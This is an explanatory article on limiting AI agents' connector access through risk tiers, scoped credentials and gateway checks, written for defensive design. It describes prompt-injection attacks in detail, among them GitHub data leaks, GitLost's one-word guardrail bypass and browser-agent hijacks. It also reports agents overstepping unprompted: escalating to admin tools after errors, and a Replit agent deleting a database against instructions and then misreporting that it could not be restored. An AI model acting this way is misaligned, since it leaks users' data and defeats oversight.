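# Restricting what AI agents can do through connected tools: risk tiers, scoped permissions and enforcement outside the model

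## What connectors are and where a tool call can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software gives the model a task, the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task is done. The model itself only produces text. It affects the world through connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment processor. A connector usually offers several actions, and the agent uses one by issuing a tool call, a structured request that names the action and supplies its arguments.

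Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how AI applications discover and call tools. Anthropic introduced it as an open-source framework in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard among AI-driven services and warns that its adoption has outpaced the development of its security model.

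An agent with access to connected tools can, for example, issue wrong refunds or pass the contents of a customer database to a stranger. Organisations therefore limit what an agent can do through its connectors. They sort actions by risk, narrow the credentials behind each connector, check tool calls in software the model does not control, restrict certain combinations of tools, and ask a person about the highest-stakes cases. Each measure acts at some point along a tool call's path, and how well it works depends on what information is available there.

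### A support agent with eleven actions

This example uses an imaginary retailer and illustrative figures. The retailer's employees answer customers' mail with the help of an agent, which has four connectors offering eleven actions in total.

| Connector | Actions |
|---|---|
| Mail | search, read, draft, send |
| Customer records | read, update, export, delete |
| Payments | look up, refund |
| Web | fetch page |

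The connector is a poor unit for deciding what to permit, because a single connector can allow actions with very different consequences. An employee can read and delete a drafted reply, but can't take it back once it has been sent to the customer. Reading one customer's record and exporting the whole table also go through the same connector, often with the same credential.

### The route of one refund

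Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a $40 order, and an employee asks the agent to sort it out. The agent searches the mailbox, reads her message, looks up her payments and finds two charges. It still has to refund one of them.

The employee's request went into the host application, the program that contains the agent. The host calls the model, keeps the conversation and manages the connections. Each connection leads to a tool server, the program that offers a connector's actions and carries them out. Before the model chooses a tool, the host requests a list of tools from every server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The host places these entries in the model's context beside the employee's request. Actions can first be restricted at this stage by leaving them off the list, because the model has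 little reason to call an action that isn't listed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, allows a server to list only what the caller's credential permits.

From all this the model generates the call. Without its metadata, an MCP request for the refund might look like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund",
            "arguments": {"payment_id": "P-1182", "amount_cents": 4000}}}
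```

The model might decline to write a tool call, but any call it writes is only text until the host sends it. The host is the first ordinary software that can refuse the call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. The *Tools* chapter adds that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that the application should show the user the arguments before sending them. These are recommendations, and the protocol cannot make a host follow them.

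The host may send the call straight to the tool server or through a gateway, a proxy that stands between agents and tool servers. The July 2026 revision of MCP made gateways easier to build. Every call over HTTP now carries its method and the tool's name in headers, the labelled lines before a message's body, so a gateway can recognise a refund without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can also have the host copy selected arguments into headers, but only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values qualify, so an amount can be copied if the schema types it as a whole number of cents but not as a decimal. Servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree, and a gateway that reads only the headers relies on them to do so.

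The tool server receives the call next. MCP requires it to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise its outputs. For a refund, it can check that payment P-1182 exists, that nobody has refunded it already and that the amount does not exceed the original charge. A given server may do none of this. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations omit authentication, and that those with authentication often fail to separate permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. The NSA published its guidance two months before the July revision, but the revision does not close the gap. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, points out that MCP's authorization layer contains no policy for individual tools or arguments, so the host's runtime or the tool server has to supply one.

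Finally, the server turns the call into a request to the outside service, here a payment processor, and attaches a credential. The processor checks whether the credential's scope (what its holder may read or change in the service) covers refunds, and issues the refund if it does.

The retailer can also force all outgoing connections through a network boundary that permits only certain destinations. This catches traffic that isn't a tool call, such as a connection that a script opens directly.

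| Where a refusal can happen | Information available there | Information missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The employee's request, the customer's message, tool descriptions, earlier results | A reliable mark of whose words count as instructions |
| Host | The same conversation, and the calls to every connector | What a tool server does once it has accepted a call |
| Gateway | Action, arguments and result of each call that passes through, from any host | The employee's request; calls that take another route |
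| Tool server | Its own calls in full, and the state of the service behind it | The conversation, and the calls to other servers |
| Outside service | The credential and the operation | Usually, who asked for the operation and why |
| Network boundary | The destination of each connection | Usually the content, so a refund and a lookup look alike |

The payments server is therefore the best place to check the refund, but among the worst places to judge why anyone wants it. By design, servers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, which keeps a customer's mail away from whoever runs the payments server. As a result, the server cannot treat a refund with more suspicion because a stranger's message led to it.

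A gateway can connect a refund with the email that the agent read a minute earlier only if it keeps its own record of which calls belong together. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions among the major changes of July, so each call now stands alone. In May 2026 the NSA judged that security proxies built for MCP were limited and still maturing, and advised caution in using them with sensitive data. If another company runs the tool server, the gateway cannot control what happens inside it. Silverlock treats a remote MCP server as a separate boundary, with its own access to further systems and its own routes out.

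When a route has several checks, they may also examine different versions of the request. If the gateway approves a $40 refund and a later component fills in the recipient, the approval did not cover who receives the money. Silverlock's remedy is to assemble the complete request first, with operation, resource, arguments and recipient, then freeze it, authorise it and execute exactly that version.

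The result then returns along the same route, and software can intervene there too. The host or gateway can still withhold a record from the model after the tool has read it, but can't stop a refund the tool has already issued. Refusals also return along this route. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. This is sensible when a date is in the wrong format. But if a refusal explains that refunds are limited to $50, the model may issue two refunds of $40 when the employee asked for one of $80.

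### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

Now suppose the customer's message ends with a line telling the agent to export the customer table and email it to an address she gives. If the model follows that line as though the employee had written it, the message has worked as a prompt injection, which is text in content the agent reads that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction.

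*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need to be able to change their task in response to text they read, so this ability is not simply a defect that better training will remove. In its example, an agent sets out to summarise an entry in a bug tracker, finds that the entry depends on another, and summarises both, which helps the user. Tool descriptions also come from outside and are meant to steer the model. The harmful cases differ in where the text came from and how far it moves the task, but current agents have no dependable record of where an instruction came from. Browsers face a similar problem with scripts that arrive while a page loads, but a browser can usually tell which address a script came from and restrict it accordingly.

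The injected line is dangerous because the agent has authority that the customer lacks. In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it proceed, and the billing information was lost.

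Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence it held, and no way to state which one it was using for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody granted the compiler that licence.

The support agent is in a similar position to the compiler, because it uses the retailer's credentials to act on text that comes partly from customers. The agent's position is harder, though, because the compiler received the user's file name in a separate field, while a model receives the employee's request and the customer's email as text in a single context. Checking the agent's credential doesn't help, because the credential is genuine and permits exports.

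Tymshare first added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a token for its statistics file and the user would give it one for the output file, so no file name a user typed could reach the billing records. In the retailer's case, the software would give the agent a token for this customer's payments, and the refund action would accept only that token. An MCP server may return something that looks similar, a handle such as a shopping basket number, for the model to pass back in later calls. Under the specification's guidance, however, a handle is only a name on a server with authentication, and the server should check the caller's authorisation each time it receives one.

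Most services offer no such tokens, so the usual recourse is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its work requires and refusing whatever the rules do not list. This is fairly tractable for a phone app, because the app does a fixed set of things and its developer can declare the permissions in advance. But Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's work becomes known only when someone types a request. A request to comment on one entry in a bug tracker requires access to that entry and its comment box, and a follow-up request to summarise the entry requires different access. The support agent needs the refund action on some days of the year, but to answer a question about a late parcel it needs only to read a message, read one record and draft a reply. A fixed set of permissions that covers all its tasks therefore gives it more access than it needs for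 almost every one of them.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a check

The retailer could write into the agent's standing instructions that it must never export records at a customer's request. Whether that amounts to enforcement can be judged against what security engineers have, since the early 1970s, called a reference monitor, the component that rules on each request a program makes to a protected resource. It must check every request without relying on an earlier approval. The programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

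An instruction in the prompt has none of these properties. No software compares the tool call with the instruction, which is only one of many passages that influence what the model writes. The text it should guard against can also interfere with it, because a message claiming that the rule has lapsed, or that the export is for an audit, enters the same context and influences the same model. Finally, the entire model applies the instruction, and a large language model is too big for anyone to verify by inspection what it will do with every input.

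A monitor that rarely fails can still give little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised requests 99% of the time and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better by searching systematically for wording that gets through.

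Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of bad calls the agent attempts, leaving fewer for later checks to catch. But Silverlock argues against relying on them: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." A second model that reads each call and judges whether it looks suspicious can also inform a decision, but it shouldn't be relied on either, because an attacker's text can influence its verdict.

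A gateway that runs ordinary code can satisfy all three conditions, but not automatically. It is always in the path only if the agent has no other way out, and an agent that can run scripts generally has one unless the network boundary closes it. It is beyond the agent's reach only if its settings are too. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the coding agent Amp rewriting its own settings file under a prompt injection. A gateway also becomes harder to keep small as it is used. Tymshare's rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s by the last time Hardy wrote it down, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program.

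Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a check at the tool call can miss what the call means. Building the gateway more carefully does not remove this limit. The problem is worst for agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, where a rule about clicks would make no sense. One system they discuss, ceLLMate, instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce. The retailer's "refund" and "export" calls are easier to check because their names describe what they do. "Send" is harder because its argument is free text, and a rule based on the action and the recipient cannot distinguish an honest answer from a copied customer record.

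### Connector firewalls and action tiers

A connector firewall is the set of checks outside the model that determine whether a tool call goes through. It usually runs in the gateway, though the host and the tool server can each run some of the checks. Ordinary software evaluates each call against a policy, which is a set of written rules for allowing, holding or refusing calls.

A policy that treated every action as a special case would soon become as unwieldy as Tymshare's file rules. Action tiers, or risk classes, keep it short. Tier 0 actions run freely. Tier 1 actions run within limits, such as a maximum amount, and the system reports them. Tier 2 actions require a person's approval, and the firewall refuses tier 3 actions. These names are not standard, and vendors use terms such as gateways, agent firewalls or tool permissions. Tiers apply to actions rather than connectors, so the retailer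 can let its agent search mail freely but require an employee to approve each message before the agent sends it.

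## How agents with broad access cause harm

An agent with connected tools can cause harm in two ways. An attacker can redirect it by placing text where the agent will read it, or the agent can overstep while carrying out a legitimate request. The difference matters when choosing restrictions. A filter for suspicious text won't stop an agent from using an administrator's tool after a timeout. Training an agent to use the weakest tool that can do its task helps little if a stranger's email has changed that task to exporting the customer table, because the export tool is then the weakest one that can do it.

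### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker could steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker may have written, and has a way to send data outside the organisation's systems (egress). The attacker plants instructions in the content, and the agent follows them, collects the private data and sends it to the attacker. If any of the three conditions is missing, the theft fails.

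The support agent has all three parts of the trifecta, and would still have them if the retailer disconnected everything except mail. The mailbox contains other customers' emails, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send text to any address. The web connector adds a less obvious way for data to leave. A URL can contain data, and whoever runs the site sees every URL the agent requests from it, so an action the retailer thinks of as reading can also send data. Willison makes the same point about loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

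He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the attack became known as EchoLeak. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Only someone who controls the whole product can do this. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and when private data comes in through one company's connector and can leave through another's, neither company can fix the combination.

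Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. That is hard with a support agent, which is useless without private data and strangers' messages. The retailer's main option is therefore to restrict what the agent can send and to whom.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still do harm in other ways. A message can talk the support agent into an undeserved refund if the agent can read the message and issue refunds, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. An attacker can also do damage without taking any data by making an agent delete things. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity used planted text to make Gemini, the agent in Google's Chrome browser,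 delete servers rented from Amazon.

### How private code reached public pages

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which their owners can make private or public. On a public repository, outsiders can file issues, which are bug reports or requests. An agent working on a public repository therefore routinely reads text written by strangers.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server, using a test account that owned a public repository and several private ones. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) reports that the researchers filed an issue containing planted instructions in the public repository, and the account's owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent read the planted issue and copied material from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed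 code change) in the public one, where anybody could read it. The material included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The owner's credential allowed every call in that sequence. Unlike in attacks that rely on a malicious tool server, the server worked as designed, and Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Willison observes that this one connector supplied all three parts of the trifecta. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching. The model's safety training did not help either, even though the agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time.

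Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and proposes a rule that software outside the model can enforce. Once the agent has made a call to one repository, the software blocks any call to a different one in the same session. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, though anyone can check the rule against the attack. The agent would still have read the planted issue, but its next call, to a private repository, would have failed.

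The rule would also block legitimate jobs that span two repositories, and it covers only GitHub's actions. An agent that began in a private repository could still email that repository's contents to an outsider if it had a mail connector. For the retailer, the equivalent rule would limit each session to one customer.

A little over a year later, Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, found much the same weakness in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in which an agent reads incoming issues and acts on them. Noma named the weakness GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the workflow Noma tested. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and text and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

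Noma's researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files (project introductions) from a private and a public repository and posted both in a public comment.

GitLost required less from the victim than the 2025 attack. In the earlier attack, the owner had to ask the agent about the issues and could have watched its calls. An automated event started the agent in GitLost, and nobody approved the comment before it appeared.

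Read access to private repositories is often a modest permission for an employee, but an agent that can read everything in an organisation and write in one public place can publish all of it. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a technology executive, Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that the private repository had only ever been an organisational boundary, which held as long as every reader was a human employee.

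GitHub had anticipated this kind of attack. Noma's researchers got past its guardrails by adding one ordinary word to the planted request, which the model then carried out instead of refusing. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, describes the feature as built with isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging. Those defences do not prevent this leak if the agent can read private files and is then permitted to post a public comment, because logging records the leak only after it has happened.

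Accounts of GitLost differ on who was at fault. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration, and therefore whoever granted the access. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes a flaw with no code fix and reports that Noma had proposed a documentation note to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub later updated its documentation, according to *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, from the newsletter of Kiteworks, a company that sells access controls. Noma maintains that the design flaw remains.

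Under both readings, someone who runs such a workflow can fix the problem by limiting the agent's credential to that public repository. The agent's job was to read one issue and answer it, and with that credential it would have had no private data to publish.

Researchers staged both of these cases, but Microsoft (2026) observed real prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI-assisted workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the instructions were in a part of the issue that browsers do not display, so a maintainer viewing the page would not have seen them, while the model read them in the raw text. These attempts are weaker evidence than a confirmed theft, but they show that the threat extends beyond security laboratories.

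Build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish code, are especially exposed. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents in these pipelines, attributes this to the access that agents inherit from the workflows they run in. The agent's job is to read what outsiders submit, but the workflow also gives it a token for the repository, and it can post comments and run commands.

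### The July 2026 attacks on tool access

Several other attacks published in July 2026 exploited the software around the model more than the model itself. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. The software approved a command because it looked safe, then published the command's output because publishing was the default. Meged considers each decision reasonable by itself, but says the two together caused the leak.

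Anthropic patched each vulnerability he reported and paid him for it, but he kept finding others. In the last round, he recovered secrets with no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes and no log entries. A network boundary that blocks connections to unknown destinations would not have stopped this.

His findings at the other two companies also concerned misplaced trust. Google's Gemini CLI failed to apply a restriction at execution time, although the operator had configured it. Google's advisory carries the maximum severity score, 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, one stage of a workflow could leave material in a shared workspace, and the next stage would trust that material.

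The support agent could fail in the same way as Anthropic's pipeline, by reading a customer's record in one permitted call and sending it to someone else in another permitted call.

Another July finding, by the company Manifold Security, involved Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. A different extension that could run scripts on Anthropic's claude.ai site could start some of Claude for Chrome's tasks by imitating a click, without any planted instructions, because Claude for Chrome did not check that a person had clicked. This is a confused deputy again, because Claude for Chrome used its user's access to Gmail on behalf of an extension that had none.

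Two restrictions limited the damage. First, Anthropic had confined such outside requests to nine fixed tasks in May, so a rogue extension could no longer supply its own instructions. Three of those tasks, though, read the user's mail, latest Google document and calendar. Second, the user had to approve the task before the agent read anything, unless they had switched on a mode that lets the agent act without asking.

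A flaw in Claude for Chrome lets rogue browser extensions trigger Gmail reads, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026). Manifold rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step in place and 9.6 without it, the article reports. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts the flaw among four attacks that separate teams published within about ten days. According to the security company Adversa AI, the others include attacks involving ChatGPT's connectors and the poisoning of agents' memory.

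Browser agents are an extreme case of broad access, since they can act in any account where the user is logged in. In August, Zenity demonstrated attacks on five of them, redirecting each with text planted in a calendar invitation, email or social media post. The researchers used Claude's extension to send phishing emails and add files to the user's Google Drive, and OpenAI's Atlas browser to make private GitHub repositories public.

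Perplexity's Comet could also read and write files on the computer, and the researchers used a calendar invitation to take over the entire machine. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. The researchers could not get Gemini in Chrome to interfere with local files, and Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything they reported.

### Overstepping with no attacker present

An agent can also exceed what its task requires when nobody has tampered with anything. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' real systems without authorisation. A more ordinary example is an agent choosing a powerful tool when a more limited one would do.

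*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose a tool with higher privileges than the task requires. It used 544 simulated scenarios across eight fields, such as databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario gives the agent a user's request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Every tool can complete the request by itself, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege one. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases. The tool descriptions contain no hint that any tool is dangerous or recommended.

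The formal definition covers the agent's first choice of tool and later ones. Let p(t) be the privilege level of a tool t, and let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out. A choice of tool h is over-privileged if U contains a tool l with p(l) < p(h).

The simulation then made each lower-privilege tool return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent called it. The tool worked if the agent tried again, while higher-privilege tools worked the first time. The agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted the scenarios in which it used any higher-privilege tool while a lower-privilege one that could do the job was still untried.

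In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student who has met all the prerequisites. The agent, running on the small model Qwen3-4B, calls the ordinary enrolment tool and receives a message to retry because the service is momentarily unreachable. Instead, it switches to an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment through and skips the usual checks, even though two other ordinary enrolment tools are available. The user gets what she asked for, so a test that only checks whether the agent finished the task can easily miss this behaviour.

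The table shows the percentage of scenarios for all eleven models. Yang and colleagues state the overall rates for Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the other overall rates can be calculated from their breakdown by type of risk. "Administrator authority" means using elevated rights when a user's rights are enough, "skipped safeguards" means bypassing validation or approval, and "wider scope" means affecting more people or systems than the task concerns.

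| Model | Overall | Administrator authority | Skipped safeguards | Wider scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 | 27.3 | 21.6 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 13.1 |
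| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 83.5 | 87.1 | 37.4 |

The other types of risk were making permanent changes where temporary ones would do and accessing more data than the task needs. Most models used an administrator's powers or skipped a check more often than they widened the scope of an action. Yang and colleagues suggest that models turn to those two actions after a failure because they directly remove an obstacle. Infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a cloud service, had some of the highest rates of risky actions.

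The more careful models overstep mostly after ordinary tools fail. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool on its first call in only 5 scenarios (fewer than 1%), but did so in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Its overall rate of 9.7% was measured in an environment where every ordinary tool fails at first, so rates would probably be lower with services that fail less often. However, an outage can affect many sessions at once, and a model's behaviour when tools are working is a poor guide to its behaviour during an outage.

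Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety method, AgentAlign, to two small models. Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is harmless, so training a model to recognise harmful requests does not teach it to avoid using excess privileges for that task.

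The researchers also instructed the model to prefer the least privileged tool, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same level before going higher. This reduced overstepping, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools started to fail, which is when the retry instruction was meant to apply.

Targeted training worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 worked examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each attempt. The base score was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools, 0.3 for using a stronger tool after trying every ordinary one, and −1 for using a stronger tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and the lower rate came from the version that reasons before it answers. Scores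 on general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection stayed within about 4% of their earlier levels.

These gains may be smaller outside the simulation. The training and test scenarios were separate but shared the same pattern of one error followed by success, so a model could have learned that pattern along with the more general habit. Even after training, Qwen3-8B used an unnecessarily strong tool in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

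All the stronger tools in this study were on the agent's list. If an operator leaves them off, no model can use them, and no training is needed. But the agent then has to stop and ask when the weaker tool isn't enough. The operator also has to know which tools are interchangeable. Yang and colleagues could arrange this in their scenarios, but a retailer would have to work it out for its own connectors.

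### Measuring attacks and the cost of defences

Demonstrations like GitLost show that an attack can work, but not how often it does or how much a defence would help. To measure these, researchers use the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. They also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with a defence switched on, because removing all of an agent's tools would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the agent useless.

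The benchmark AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures both whether an agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out an attacker's goal. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel service, and contains 97 legitimate tasks. Pairing these with attackers' goals in the same setting gives 629 security tests. In each test, the agent works on the user's task and encounters the attacker's text in the result of a tool call. Ordinary code then grades the agent on what it did, regardless of what it said it would do, by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account.

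The retailer could build a small version of this. Suppose it runs 200 legitimate tasks and 100 attacks. Without a firewall, the agent completes 180 tasks and 20 attacks succeed, so utility is 90% and the attack success rate is 20%. If the retailer blocks all sending once the agent has read a customer's message, perhaps 2 attacks succeed, but the agent completes only 60 tasks because nearly every reply follows a message. These figures are invented, but real defences also give up some utility to stop more attacks.

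A low attack success rate can mislead because it covers only the attacks tested. Attackers who adapt their wording to a particular defence can do better than a fixed set of attacks from 2024, so a good score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a current model resists attack. The rate also counts an attack that obtains one introductory file the same as one that obtains the entire customer table. If a retailer limits the credential used for record lookups to one customer's records instead of everyone's, attacks might succeed just as often but expose far less data. A useful test therefore records what each successful attack obtained.

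The newer evidence from Zenity's browser tests has a different weakness. Planted text redirected all five products in 2026, which is enough to refute a claim that any of them was immune. But successful demonstrations don't include a count of all attempts, so these results cannot give an attack success rate for the current models or show which of them is more resistant. Neither these tests nor AgentDojo's attack success rate covers cases where an agent oversteps without an attacker. An organisation that wants to measure both risks needs tests with planted text and tests with ordinary faults.

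### Matching restrictions to failures in the support agent

The support agent can fail in all of these ways, and different restrictions address different failures.

| What goes wrong | Cause | Restriction that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exports the customer table because an email told it to | Attacker's text | Leave export off the agent's list and use a credential that cannot export |
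| The agent puts another customer's record in a reply | Attacker's text | Limit lookups to the customer whose message the agent is answering |
| The agent puts private data in the address of a page it fetches | Attacker's text | Allow only listed sites, or refuse web requests once the agent has read a record |
| The agent pays a refund that nobody is owed | Attacker's text or the agent's own error | Cap the amount, check it against the original charge and require approval above the cap |
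| A refund times out, and the agent issues it again | The agent's response to a fault | Have the payments server refuse a second refund of the same charge |
| A lookup fails, and the agent exports the whole table to find one record | The agent's response to a fault | Leave export off the agent's list |
| Another program starts a task as if an employee had asked for it | Forged request | Have the host verify who made the request, and require approval before sending or paying |

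Removing the export action prevents two of these failures, which have different causes, and has little downside if answering customers never requires an export. Sending is harder to restrict because the agent has to include some private information in most replies. Limiting record lookups to one customer helps only if the same limit applies to mail. Otherwise the agent can find another customer's letter in the mailbox and copy it into the reply. Even with both limits, the agent could still send the right customer's details to the wrong address, so the firewall also has to check the recipient against the address on the customer's record.

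## Sorting actions into risk tiers

The support agent's eleven actions need different restrictions, so the retailer has to list and classify them before it can write any rules. Each tool server supplies part of the list when the host requests its tools. The retailer should add anything the host itself lets the agent do, such as running scripts or opening files, because no tool server lists those actions.

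The list of tools to sort can be long. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from one part of the official MCP registry and tried to start each one. Among the 195 that worked, the median server offered eight tools and the largest 300. Agents are also using more consequential tools. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, cite a count by Stein in which tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

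### Scoring each action

An action's risk depends mostly on what it changes, who can undo it, who outside the organisation receives information, how sensitive the data is, and how much one call can affect. The table shows how the retailer might sort actions by these factors. The cut-offs are illustrative, and a bank or a hospital would choose others.

| Question | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
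|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it change? | Nothing, or a draft | One record, or a small sum of money | Where messages go, or a larger sum | Who has access, or whether a record exists |
| Who can undo it? | There is nothing to undo, or the agent can | An employee can, or the retailer accepts the loss | Only the recipient can | Nobody can |
| Who outside receives information? | Nobody | A service on a fixed list | The customer the agent is answering | Anyone else |
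| How sensitive is the data? | Public or routine | One customer's mail, orders and payments | Identity documents or health details | Passwords and keys |
| How much can one call affect? | A few items | One customer, or up to $50 | Up to $500 | More than $500, or many customers |

An action goes in the highest tier that any of its five answers falls in. For sending a reply to a customer, the answers fall in tiers 0, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the action goes in tier 2. Averaging them would give 1.2, which would let the agent send messages without approval even though nobody at the retailer can take back a sent message.

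An action counts as tier 3 if nobody can answer one of the questions used to classify it, or if nobody has classified it at all. Otherwise the owner of a tool server could give the agent a new ability by adding a tool. tianpan.co's *The Expensive-to-Undo Tool Taxonomy*, an essay for people who build agents, recommends software that blocks any tool without a risk class from loading. The retailer can also put an action in tier 3 just because the agent's job never requires it.

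A limit should lower an action's tier only if software enforces it. If the tool server returns only one customer's record per session, the action should be rated as affecting one customer. If the limit appears only in the agent's prompt, the action should be rated as affecting every customer in the table.

Whoever scores an action also has to check that someone can undo it. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* describes an agent that erased a live database in July 2025 while working for the company SaaStr on the coding platform Replit. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent had instructions to change nothing, but its credential worked on the live system. Afterwards it falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. That error was harmless, but falsely reporting that a backup existed would have been much worse. The retailer should therefore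 restore a deleted test record itself before it counts deletion as reversible.

### How published schemes classify the same action

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts actions into three classes in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS tells customers to write these classes as policies that the gateway enforces. There is no class for refused actions, but a separate automated filter removes actions that violate a policy before a reviewer sees them.

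Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* instead lists the kinds of action that require a person's approval: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments, and updates to systems of record (the databases an organisation treats as authoritative). Stanford separately rates each AI system as low, moderate or high risk, largely according to the data it handles. The rating determines how closely the university supervises the system. For example, high-risk systems need an annual review and a tested way to switch them off. But the rating covers the system as a whole, so a firewall can't use it to determine which calls to hold.

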